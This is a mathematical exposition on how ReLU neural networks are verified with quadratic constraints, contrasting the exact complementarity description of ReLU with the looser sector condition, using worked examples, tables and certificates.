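# Exact quadratic constraints for ReLU compared with the [0,1] sector condition

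## Why replace ReLU by quadratic constraints at all?

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function y = max(0, x). Many neural networks use it as their activation function, which turns each neuron's pre-activation x into its post-activation y. Some methods for proving properties of a trained network replace the function with quadratic equations and inequalities that x and y satisfy. One common description, the exact form, consists of y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. Another, the sector condition, is the single inequality y(y − x) ≤ 0, which places y between 0 and x. The choice between them affects which true properties a method can prove and how much computing the proof takes.

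### The verification problem

A feedforward network takes an input y₀, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and processes it in layers. Layer k first computes its pre-activations, xₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ, where training has fixed the weight matrix Wₖ and the bias vector bₖ. It then applies ReLU to each coordinate, which gives the post-activations yₖ = max(0, xₖ). After the last ReLU layer, the network applies one more affine map (a matrix multiplication and a shift) to produce the output f(y₀).

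A safety question specifies a set U of allowed inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. The network f is safe if every input in U gives an output in S, written f(U) ⊆ S. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier. U contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains the outputs in which the correct class has the highest score. A proof of safety then rules out all adversarial examples within that limit, meaning images deliberately altered by small amounts to make the network misclassify them.

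Testing cannot settle the question, because U contains infinitely many images and a better attack might succeed where another failed. Shortly before Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) took up the problem in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, a single set of new attacks had broken seven defences published at one machine learning conference that year.

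An exact answer is possible in principle, because each ReLU is either off (y = 0) or on (y = x). Once the on/off pattern of all the neurons is fixed, the network is affine, and if linear inequalities define U and S, linear programming can check that pattern quickly. But if n neurons are undecided, meaning their pre-activations can be positive or negative over the allowed inputs, there may be as many as 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Many patterns never occur, and good solvers rule out large groups of them without checking each one. Even so, the problem is NP-hard in general, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas point out in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that earlier exact methods could need several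 hours or more for one input to a network of about 100 hidden neurons, although Tjeng and Tedrake had by then extended exact verification to larger networks through careful preprocessing.

### Keeping the constraints and dropping the function

The alternative is to answer an easier question whose positive answer still settles the original one. Fazlyab and colleagues remove the activation functions from the network but keep the constraints these functions impose on their inputs and outputs. The affine equations between layers stay the same. The resulting system of equations and inequalities may allow several values of y for the same x, so it describes a collection of possible behaviours rather than a single network. The analyst then tries to prove the property for all of them.

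Such a proof is sound, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe network. It covers every actual run of the network, because each run satisfies both the affine equations and the retained constraints, which hold at every point of the ReLU graph. The proof remains sound however loose the constraints are, though loose constraints make some true properties unprovable.

A network can be safe even when the proof fails. For example, suppose a single neuron has a pre-activation x between −1 and 1, and the analyst retains only the constraint 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 on its output y. ReLU satisfies y − x ≤ 1.5, because y − x never exceeds 1 on this interval. But the pair x = −1, y = 1 satisfies the retained constraint and gives y − x = 2, so the proof fails even though ReLU never produces this pair. Showing that a network is unsafe requires an input that the network maps outside S.

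False alarms of this kind probably occur in practice. Raghunathan and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and a four-layer network, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. A standard attack, which searches for a harmful change by repeated gradient steps, succeeded on 9% of the images. The method failed to certify 18%, so about 9% of the images had neither a successful attack nor a proof of safety. Some of these may still be unsafe. After the attack, the correct class led by only 1.2 on average on the uncertified images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones, and a stronger attack might close the smaller gap.

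### Quadratic constraints, multipliers and the S-procedure

A quadratic constraint (QC) on a function is a quadratic inequality in the function's inputs and outputs that holds at every point of its graph. Fazlyab and colleagues write it as vᵀQv ≥ 0, where Q is a symmetric matrix, v = (x, φ(x), 1), and φ is the activation function. Control engineers traditionally left out the final 1, but including it allows linear and constant terms, and so constraints such as φ(x) ≥ 0.

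The attraction of quadratic constraints is that a computer can search for proofs built from them. A toy problem that has nothing to do with ReLU shows how. Suppose that s² + t² ≤ 1, so that the point (s, t) lies in the unit disc. The claim is that st ≤ ½. The proof is one identity:

½ − st = ½(1 − s² − t²) + ½(s − t)²

The first term on the right is nonnegative by assumption and the second is a square, so the left side is nonnegative, as claimed. The factor ½ in front of the assumed constraint is its multiplier, meaning its weight when the proof adds constraints. The S-procedure proves one quadratic inequality from others in this way, by writing it as their weighted sum plus squares.

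The multiplier can be found by a routine calculation. Let c be the bound to prove and λ ≥ 0 the unknown multiplier. We need c − st − λ(1 − s² − t²) to be nonnegative for all s and t. This expression equals vᵀMv, where v = (s, t, 1) and the rows of M are (λ, −½, 0), (−½, λ, 0) and (0, 0, c − λ). A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of this M are λ − ½, λ + ½ and c − λ. These are all nonnegative when λ ≥ ½ and c ≥ λ, so the best bound is c = ½, with λ = ½.

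Minimising c under this condition is a small semidefinite program (SDP). An SDP is a convex optimisation problem in which a symmetric matrix must be positive semidefinite and its entries depend linearly on the unknowns. Algorithms solve such programs in polynomial time. The multipliers they return are a certificate, because anyone can insert them and check that the matrix is positive semidefinite.

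An equality gives the search more freedom than an inequality, because its multiplier may have either sign. Suppose the point lies on the unit circle, s² + t² = 1, and the claim is s² + st + t² ≥ ½. The identity

s² + st + t² − ½ = −½(1 − s² − t²) + ½(s + t)²

proves it with the multiplier −½. The negative weight does no harm, since the bracket it multiplies is zero. For the whole disc the same proof would be invalid, and rightly so, because the claim is false at the centre. The exact form of ReLU contains an equality where the sector condition has only an inequality.

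The S-procedure can fail to prove a true implication. When there is only one constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, Yakubovich's S-Lemma guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists whenever the implication holds. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo, 2023) restates this result and notes that, in general, suitable multipliers may not exist even when the implication holds. A network has at least one constraint for each neuron, plus those that describe the input set, so the guarantee does not apply. A proof attempt can therefore fail even when the retained constraints imply the property.

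In a network, s and t are the pre- and post-activations, and Fazlyab and colleagues combine the weighted constraints into one large matrix inequality. If a solver finds multipliers that satisfy it, the network is safe.

### Where the two descriptions come from

The sector condition is much older than the verification of neural networks. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied control systems with a nonlinear actuator, the component that carries out the controller's commands. In the general form of the problem, a known linear system and an uncertain nonlinear component feed into each other. The engineer knows only that the component's graph lies between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. As a quadratic constraint, this is (y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0, which becomes y(y − x) ≤ 0 for slopes 0 and 1. Engineers call the system absolutely stable if it returns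 to rest for every nonlinearity in the sector, and the task is to find conditions on the linear part that guarantee this.

The S-procedure grew out of the same problem. A standard stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases as the system moves. If that quantity is quadratic, the engineer has to show that one quadratic inequality (the energy does not increase) follows from another (the sector condition). Lur'e and Postnikov used the S-procedure in 1944 without a theoretical justification, which Yakubovich and his students provided in 1971.

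For decades the method was practical only for small systems. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994) recount in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* that the first researchers solved their inequalities by hand, for systems of second or third order, and that the graphical criteria of the 1960s did not extend usefully to systems with more than one nonlinearity. A neural network has one nonlinearity per neuron, so analysing one this way was not practical until the 1980s, when researchers recognised the inequalities as convex optimisation problems and Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed efficient interior-point algorithms for them.

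In Lur'e's setting, the engineer did not know the nonlinearity and wanted a guarantee that covered every candidate, so the description was deliberately coarse. That generality is still useful. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin et al., 2022) designs neural network controllers with sector bounds alone, and lists both ReLU and the smooth function tanh as members of the sector [0, 1]. But ReLU is known exactly, so an analyst who uses only the sector condition discards available information about it.

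The equation y(y − x) = 0 in the exact form is a complementarity condition, meaning that two nonnegative quantities have product zero, so at least one of them is zero. Such conditions first appeared in optimisation, among the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum under inequality constraints, where each constraint either holds with equality or has a zero multiplier. *Equivalence of Linear Complementarity Problems* (2021) lists later uses in electrical circuits, mechanics, economics and ReLU layers.

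The most intuitive case comes from mechanics, where a robot's foot and the floor have a gap between them and exert a contact force on each other. Neither the gap nor the force can be negative, and the force is zero unless the gap has closed. ReLU has the same structure, with y in place of the force and y − x in place of the gap. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues prove in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) that, for any given x, the only y that satisfies these conditions is max(0, x). They also write a whole ReLU network as one complementarity problem with one unknown per neuron.

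Verification remains hard after this rewriting because the equation y(y − x) = 0 is nonconvex and still contains the choice between on and off. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) uses complementarity constraints to avoid integer variables in optimisation problems with embedded ReLU networks. The resulting problems scale much better, but standard solvers find only local optima. A local optimum may be good enough for a design problem. In verification, where the aim is to bound the worst-case error, it may reveal an attack but does not rule out a worse input.

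Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) turned the exact description into a proof method. They presented the three constraints as their key insight and relaxed the nonconvex problem to an SDP, whose optimal value bounds the worst case from above. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used the same constraints in the S-procedure. They credited the earlier paper but reached the constraints from control theory, by observing that the ReLU graph lies exactly on the boundary of the sector [0, 1]. The exact form is now a standard starting point. For example, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) takes it as given for the single neuron and seeks more precision from the links between neurons and from tighter bounds on their pre-activations.

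## Which input–output pairs does each description admit?

A description admits a pair (x, y) if the pair satisfies all of the description's constraints. ReLU produces only one y for each x, but a description may admit other values of y, and a proof that uses the description must hold for those values too.

### One output for each input

Fix a pre-activation x and suppose that y satisfies the exact form. Since y(y − x) = 0, y is either 0 or x. Since y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it must be the larger of the two, max(0, x). Conversely, max(0, x) satisfies all three constraints because it equals either 0 or x and is at least as large as both. The exact form therefore admits one y for each x, and the admitted pairs make up the ReLU graph. Raghunathan and colleagues gave the same argument when they introduced the constraints.

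*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls y ≥ 0 positivity and y ≥ x positive complement. The complement is y − x, which for ReLU equals max(0, −x). So the exact form splits x into a positive part y and a negative part y − x.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) describes activation functions by semialgebraic sets, which are sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU has an exact description of this kind, but tanh does not, because it satisfies no polynomial equation. Any polynomial description of tanh therefore admits some pairs with y ≠ tanh(x). The paper's example for tanh combines the sector condition with −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. At x = 2 it admits every y from 0 to 1, although tanh(2) is about 0.96.

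### The double wedge

The sector condition y(y − x) ≤ 0 admits every y between 0 and x, including both ends. The product is at most zero exactly when one factor is at most zero and the other is at least zero. If x is positive, y − x is the smaller factor, so y − x ≤ 0 ≤ y, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ x. If x is negative, y is the smaller factor, so y ≤ 0 ≤ y − x, which gives x ≤ y ≤ 0. If x = 0, the condition becomes y² ≤ 0, so y = 0.

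Completing the square gives the same result, since y(y − x) ≤ 0 is equivalent to (y − x/2)² ≤ (x/2)². For each x, the admitted values of y form an interval of length |x| centred on x/2.

On a plot, these intervals fill two wedges that meet at the origin. One lies between the positive x-axis and the diagonal y = x, and the other lies directly opposite. The double wedge is exactly the union of the lines y = kx with k between 0 and 1. To see this, take any pair with x ≠ 0 and set k = y/x. Then

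y(y − x) = k(k − 1)x²,

which is zero or negative exactly when 0 ≤ k ≤ 1. The only admitted pair with x = 0 is the origin, and it lies on all the lines.

Some papers, such as *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020), call a function φ sector bounded if φ(0) = 0 and the ratio φ(x)/x stays within a fixed interval. The quadratic version needs no separate requirement at zero because it already forces y = 0 when x = 0. The sigmoid function equals ½ at x = 0, so it violates the sector condition even though its slope always lies between 0 and 1.

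A function satisfies the sector condition if its whole graph lies in the double wedge. The ratio k at one x does not restrict the ratio at any other. For example, the function that equals x when |x| ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise satisfies the condition but jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. A slope restriction would exclude it, because the line joining its points at x = 0.99 and x = 1 has slope 100. *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) describes the large number of admitted functions as the main problem with sector bounds, since a result based on them has to hold for every function in the sector.

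For some functions, knowing the range of x narrows the sector. *Amplitude-Dependent Bode Diagrams via Scaled Relative Graphs* (2026) lets the bounds on φ(x)/x depend on an amplitude A and imposes them only for |x| ≤ A. With A = 2, the ratio for tanh is at least about 0.48, so the sector's lower line can have slope 0.48 instead of 0. This does not narrow the sector for ReLU, because its ratio is 0 at every negative x and 1 at every positive x, however small A is. Bounds on x narrow ReLU's sector only if they determine whether the neuron is on or off. In that case, Fazlyab and colleagues reduce the sector to a single line, y = 0 for a neuron that is always off and y = x for one that is always on.

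### Eight pairs tested

The table below tests four outputs at x = 2 and four at x = −2. The correct ReLU outputs are 2 and 0.

| Pair (x, y) | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ x | Value of y(y − x) | Equality y(y − x) = 0 | Sector y(y − x) ≤ 0 | Exact form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| (2, 1) | yes | no | −1 | no | yes | no |
| (2, 0) | yes | no | 0 | yes | yes | no |
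| (2, 3) | yes | yes | 3 | no | no | no |
| (−2, 0) | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| (−2, −1) | no | yes | −1 | no | yes | no |
| (−2, −2) | no | yes | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| (−2, 1) | yes | yes | 3 | no | no | no |

The exact form admits two of the eight pairs, and the sector condition admits six. Of the four false pairs in the sector, (2, 1) and (−2, −1) lie inside the wedges, and in both the output is half the input. The other two lie on the edges. At (2, 0) the neuron outputs 0 when it should output 2, and at (−2, −2) it outputs −2 when it should output 0. The sector condition excludes (2, 3) and (−2, 1), whose outputs are too large.

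### Taking the constraints apart

Used alone, the equality y(y − x) = 0 admits every pair on the lines y = 0 and y = x, which form the boundary of the [0,1] sector. ReLU follows y = 0 for negative x and y = x for positive x, but the equality does not determine which line applies where. The zero function, the identity y = x, and min(0, x), which Vahedi Noori and colleagues call the flipped ReLU, therefore satisfy it too. Together with ReLU, these are the only continuous functions that do, because a continuous function can change lines only at the origin, where the lines cross. If jumps are allowed, infinitely many more functions satisfy the equality, including the function above that jumps at x = 1.

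Without the equality, the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x require only that y ≥ max(0, x), so they admit every point on or above the ReLU graph. This region is convex, because it is the intersection of two half-planes, but it has no upper limit. At x = 2, for example, it contains both y = 3 and y = 1,000. The two inequalities therefore give the exact minimum of y, max(0, x), but no maximum. Linear-programming methods also use them as the lower edges of their ReLU relaxation, as Raghunathan and colleagues explain, and obtain an upper edge from bounds on x.

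Adding just one of the inequalities to the equality removes one of the two half-lines that lie outside the ReLU graph. Adding y ≥ 0 removes the negative half of the line y = x but keeps the whole line y = 0, so the admitted set is the ReLU graph plus the positive x-axis, which contains (2, 0). Adding y ≥ x instead removes the positive half of y = 0 but keeps the whole line y = x, so the admitted set is the ReLU graph plus the negative half of the diagonal, which contains (−2, −2). Either inequality excludes the flipped ReLU, but y ≥ 0 still admits the zero function and y ≥ x still admits the identity.

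The sector condition behaves in a similar way, except that a filled wedge takes the place of the spurious half-line:

| Constraints kept | Admitted y when x > 0 | Admitted y when x < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 or x | 0 or x |
| y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x | x and above | 0 and above |
| Equality and y ≥ 0 | 0 or x | 0 |
| Equality and y ≥ x | x | 0 or x |
| Sector | from 0 to x | from x to 0 |
| Sector and y ≥ 0 | from 0 to x | 0 |
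| Sector and y ≥ x | x | from x to 0 |
| Sector, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x | x | 0 |

Adding the positivity inequality therefore makes the sector condition exact for negative x, and adding the positive complement inequality makes it exact for positive x.

### The sector condition plus two signs

The last row of the table admits exactly the ReLU graph, although it contains no equality. The reason is short. If y ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0, then their product is nonnegative:

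y(y − x) ≥ 0.

The sector condition states that y(y − x) ≤ 0. The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x imply that y(y − x) ≥ 0, so all three can hold only if y(y − x) = 0, which is the equality in the exact form. That equality also implies the sector condition, so the exact form is equivalent to the sector condition together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

Khalife and colleagues write the exact form with the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 instead of the equality. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) had already used both versions in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, the equality for a general network and the inequality for a single-neuron network. The two versions admit the same pairs but allow different multipliers.

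Neither the ReLU graph nor the double wedge defined by the sector condition y(y − x) ≤ 0 is convex. The pairs (−2, 0) and (2, 2) lie on the ReLU graph and therefore in the wedge, but their midpoint (0, 1) is in neither set, since y(y − x) = 1 there. Relaxing the equality y(y − x) = 0 to an inequality therefore does not make the set convex.

The sector condition requires the product y(y − x) to be nonpositive, but when the product is negative, it doesn't determine which factor is negative. The pairs (x, y) = (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give a product of −1, although y − x is negative in the first and y is negative in the second. For ReLU, neither factor is ever negative.

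*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes complementarity as stronger than the sector condition. This is correct when each is used alone, because complementarity admits only two lines, while the sector condition admits two filled wedges. But complementarity also lacks the sign information, so it still admits (2, 0) and (−2, −2). Once the two sign inequalities are added, complementarity excludes no more pairs than the sector condition does.

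The exact description extends to slopes other than 0 and 1. For y = max(αx, βx), Fazlyab and colleagues state it as the equality (y − αx)(y − βx) = 0 with the inequalities y ≥ αx and y ≥ βx. The same proof works because both factors are again nonnegative. This form covers leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero.

### From one neuron to a layer

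For a layer of n neurons, x and y are vectors, and the constraints yᵢ ≥ 0, yᵢ ≥ xᵢ and yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) = 0 apply to every i. The proof for a single neuron shows that they fix each yᵢ, so the 3n constraints admit exactly one vector y for each x.

If all n neurons satisfy the sector condition, y lies in a box whose ith side runs from 0 to xᵢ. When no xᵢ is zero, the equalities alone admit only the 2ⁿ corners of this box, one for each on/off pattern. Adding the sign inequalities leaves only the corner that ReLU produces.

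A looser sector condition, which Fazlyab and colleagues give in a general matrix form, applies to a whole layer. For slopes 0 and 1, it requires only that the sum of the products yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) be at most zero, so one neuron can violate its own condition if another offsets the violation. For x = (4, 3) and y = (2, 4), the products are −4 and 4, so the pair passes, although the second neuron turns 3 into 4. The summed condition replaces the box with the ball that passes through all its corners.

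Adding the sign inequalities makes even this loose condition exact. They make every product nonnegative, so if the sum is at most zero, every product must be zero. Therefore, 2n sign inequalities and one quadratic inequality describe a layer of n neurons exactly, although a proof may still benefit from a separate multiplier for each neuron.

For a whole network, Detailleur and colleagues combine the exact constraints of all the layers with the equation for the output. The input determines the first layer's pre-activations, the exact constraints determine its post-activations, and the same happens in each later layer. So for a given input, the combined constraints admit only the true output.

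Under the sector condition, uncertainty about one layer's output carries into the next. Suppose one neuron has pre-activation 2 and post-activation y₁, and the next has pre-activation 1 − y₁. ReLU gives y₁ = 2, so the second neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. The sector condition allows any y₁ from 0 to 2, so the second pre-activation can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and even its sign is uncertain. The second output can also be anything between −1 and 1.

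## Why can the sector condition not tell ReLU from a linear gain?

A linear gain is a map y = kx with a fixed number k. If k is between 0 and 1, the graph of this map lies in the double wedge, as does the graph of ReLU. Any proof that uses only the sector condition therefore applies to the linear gain as well as to ReLU. Many true statements about ReLU networks become false when such gains replace the neurons, so these statements cannot be proved from the sector condition alone.

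### From one certificate to many networks

Suppose a sector-only certificate proves f ≥ c for a ReLU network on every input in U. The certificate is an identity, like the one for the unit disc, in which f − c equals the sum of a term λᵢyᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) for each neuron, with a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, similar terms for the constraints that define U, and some squares. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any values of the post-activations yᵢ.

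Now replace each neuron by a gain, yᵢ = kᵢxᵢ, with kᵢ between 0 and 1. The neuron's term becomes

λᵢkᵢ(1 − kᵢ)xᵢ²,

which is never negative. The terms for U and the squares are nonnegative as before, so f ≥ c also holds for the new network. The certificate has proved the property for a network that contains no ReLU at all.

The gains can differ between neurons and from one input to the next, because the identity applies to each input separately. ReLU is a gain that changes with the input, equal to 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. The sector condition keeps the gain between 0 and 1 but does not tie it to the sign of x.

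Therefore, if even one choice of gains gives a network that violates the property, no sector-only certificate exists. This holds whether or not the proof uses the S-procedure, because any proof based only on the retained constraints applies to every gain network that satisfies them, as well as to the ReLU network.

Looking for a violation takes little computation. The network is affine when the gains are fixed, so an analyst can set all the gains to 0, then all to 1, and check each case by linear programming before starting a semidefinite program.

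Setting the gains to 0 matters most for neural network controllers. For example, the state of the system s(t+1) = 2s(t) + u(t) doubles at every step unless a controller acts. The controller u = −2 ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(−s) equals −2s, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, so it brings the state to zero in one step. But the sector condition also allows both ReLUs to be replaced by gains of 0, in which case the control is zero and the state keeps doubling. A proof that uses only the sector condition therefore cannot show that the loop is stable.

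Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025) derive the same restriction algebraically in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*. For slopes between 0 and 1, one block of their matrix inequality can hold only if the linear part of the system is stable when the neurons contribute nothing. The controllers of Junnarkar and colleagues can meet this requirement even when the system they control is unstable, because they include a linear path that bypasses the neurons.

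### A two-neuron network that computes |x|

Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

on the interval from −1 to 1. For positive x the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. For negative x the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So f(x) = |x|, which is never negative. Suppose an analyst wants to prove only the much weaker statement f ≥ −0.5.

The pre-activations are x and −x. If gains k₁ and k₂ replace the neurons, the output is

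k₁x − k₂x = (k₁ − k₂)x.

With k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1, this expression equals −1 at x = 1, so the sector condition cannot prove f ≥ −0.5 or any other lower bound above −1. At x = 1, the condition allows every output from −1 to 1, although the network outputs exactly 1.

The bound −1 itself does have a sector-only certificate. Writing y₁ and y₂ for the post-activations, so that f = y₁ + y₂, it is

f + 1 = y₁(x − y₁) + y₂(−x − y₂) + ½(1 − x²) + ½(1 + y₁ + y₂)² + ½(x − y₁ + y₂)².

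The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the sector condition, the third is nonnegative because x lies between −1 and 1, and the last two are squares. The S-procedure therefore gives the best bound the sector condition allows, but that bound is still too weak.

The sign inequalities give the true bound, f ≥ 0. Adding y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 proves it, and so does adding y₁ ≥ x and y₂ ≥ −x. Each proof needs only two multipliers, both equal to 1, and no squares.

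The sector condition weakens only the lower bound. A sector-only certificate still proves the upper bound f ≤ 1, because (k₁ − k₂)x never exceeds 1 on this interval.

### Slope constraints still admit a common gain

A slope restriction excludes the discontinuous functions that the sector condition admits, but it still admits linear gains, because the line y = kx has slope k between any two of its points.

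Fazlyab and colleagues also apply the slope restriction between neurons. All neurons use the same activation function, so the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) from two different neurons are two points on one graph. The slope between them must lie between 0 and 1, which gives

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ − (xᵢ − xⱼ)) ≤ 0.

A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 such constraints. For example, they require two neurons with the same pre-activation x to have the same output, whereas the sector condition alone lets their outputs differ by as much as |x|. Fazlyab and colleagues expect the largest benefit in deep networks, where the constraints link neurons in different layers.

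But if all neurons have the same gain k between 0 and 1, the left side becomes k(k − 1)(xᵢ − xⱼ)², which is never positive. The slope constraints exclude many combinations of unequal gains, but they allow every such common gain.

In the |x| network, replacing both ReLUs with the same linear gain k in [0,1] gives the output kx − kx = 0, which violates f(x) ≥ x at x = 1. Sector and slope constraints allow this replacement, so they don't imply f(x) ≥ x or even f(x) ≥ x/2. The exact form gives y₁ ≥ x and y₂ ≥ 0, which add up to f(x) ≥ x.

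Slope constraints fail to prove f ≥ −0.5 because they also allow the flipped ReLU, min(0, x), whose slopes lie between 0 and 1 as well. The flipped ReLU turns the network's output into −|x|, so the best lower bound stays at −1 even with every slope constraint added. A common gain cannot explain this failure, because it gives an output of 0, which satisfies f ≥ −0.5.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

In a feedback loop, the same neuron acts at every time step, which allows constraints that link different times. Zames–Falb multipliers are weights that combine a neuron's inputs and outputs at different times into inequalities that hold for every function φ with φ(0) = 0 and slopes between 0 and 1. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, use a finite version with one weight mᵢ for each time difference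 i. The weight m₀ belongs to products at the same time. All other weights must be zero or negative, and the sum of all the weights must be at least zero. The inequality is then

Σ mₛ₋ₜ y(s)(x(t) − y(t)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of times s and t up to any chosen end time.

For y = kx, the left side becomes k(1 − k) Σ mₛ₋ₜ x(s)x(t). This is nonnegative because m₀ is at least as large as all the other weights together in absolute value. In the simplest case, m₀ = 1 and m₁ = −1, the sum is

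Σ (x(t)² − x(t)x(t−1)) = ½ Σ (x(t) − x(t−1))² + ½x(T)²,

where T is the end time and x is zero before time 0. A gain that changes over time may violate such an inequality, but a constant gain never does.

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding constraints for whole layers, where the weights become matrices. A constant gain shared by all the neurons also satisfies these constraints.

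Two results limit what a richer family of slope-based constraints could add. For a layer at a single time, Vahedi Noori and colleagues note that an earlier theorem implies the known family is already the largest valid for all slope-restricted functions through the origin. For signals over time, Khong and Su (2020), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, showed that Zames–Falb constraints characterise monotonicity completely, so other constraints satisfied by all monotone functions bring no further benefit in stability proofs. They left open whether every loop that is stable for all such functions has a Zames–Falb proof.

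Any constraint that holds for every function through the origin with slope restricted to [0,1] also holds for the linear gain y = kx with 0 ≤ k ≤ 1, because the gain is one of those functions. To exclude the gain, a proof must use a property of ReLU that the gain lacks.

Linear gains limit what slope-based stability tests can certify. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) defines the Nyquist value of a loop as the largest K for which the loop is stable with every linear gain up to K. No slope-based test can certify stability beyond this value, but experiments on one loop confirm that tests using ReLU's own properties can.

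### Which exact constraint rejects which gain

Substituting y = kx into the exact form turns its three constraints into kx ≥ 0, (k − 1)x ≥ 0 and k(k − 1)x² = 0. For a neuron whose pre-activation takes both signs, the results are:

| Gain | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ x | y(y − x) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | holds | fails for x > 0 | holds |
| 0 < k < 1 | fails for x < 0 | fails for x > 0 | fails for x ≠ 0 |
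| k = 1 | fails for x < 0 | holds | holds |

The gain k = 0 violates only y ≥ x, and the gain k = 1 violates only y ≥ 0. Gains strictly between 0 and 1 violate all three constraints. Together, the two sign inequalities rule out every linear gain, while the equality rules out all of them except 0 and 1.

Those two exceptions matter because the worst gain networks use only gains of 0 and 1. If we fix the input of a feedforward network and vary the gain of a single neuron, that neuron's pre-activation stays the same, so the network's output changes linearly with the gain and is lowest at 0 or 1. The same is true of each neuron in turn, so some combination of zeros and ones gives the lowest output that any gains can produce.

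The equality admits all these combinations, so replacing the sector inequality with it, without adding the sign inequalities, does not change the lowest admitted output. In the |x| network, the gains k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1 satisfy both equalities and still give an output of −1. The equality's multipliers are less restricted, which may help the S-procedure get closer to the lowest admitted output, but only the sign inequalities can raise that output.

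Some stability methods allow only constraints without linear terms, so they cannot use y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x directly. Vahedi Noori and colleagues multiply these inequalities in pairs instead. For two neurons this gives, for example, y₁y₂ ≥ 0 and (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂) ≥ 0. If both neurons have the same linear gain k, the products become k²x₁x₂ and (k − 1)²x₁x₂. When the pre-activations have opposite signs, as in the |x| network, at least one of these is negative, so no common gain satisfies both constraints, although the flipped ReLU still does.

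### Bounds on the pre-activation do not narrow the sector

In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), Yin, Seiler and Arcak consider the global sector too coarse for many stability proofs, so they narrow it with bounds on each pre-activation.

Narrowing the sector to fit a bounded input range works well for tanh. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the ratio tanh(x)/x lies between about 0.92 and 1. The tanh counterpart of the |x| network is tanh(x) + tanh(−x), whose true output is always 0. Its two gains can differ by at most about 0.08, so the narrower sector keeps the output within about 0.04 of zero.

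Restricting the input to such an interval does not narrow the sector for ReLU, because its two extreme gains, 0 and 1, both occur on any interval that has zero in its interior. In the |x| network, the lowest output that the sector condition allows is −0.5 on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and −ε on the interval from −ε to ε. The error shrinks only because the inputs shrink. If a pre-activation can range from −0.001 to 10, its sector is still [0, 1], even though the neuron is on for almost all of that range.

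Intervals can help in two other ways. An analyst can keep them as separate constraints on the deeper neurons, which excludes any gain network whose pre-activations leave their intervals. The analyst can also split the input range. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron of the |x| network is on and the second is off, so f(x) = x. For x between −1 and 0, the first is off and the second is on, so f(x) = −x. Together, the two cases prove f ≥ 0. But this proof uses more than the sector condition, because it relies on the definition of ReLU to choose the correct edge of the sector in each case. The number of cases can also double with each undecided neuron.

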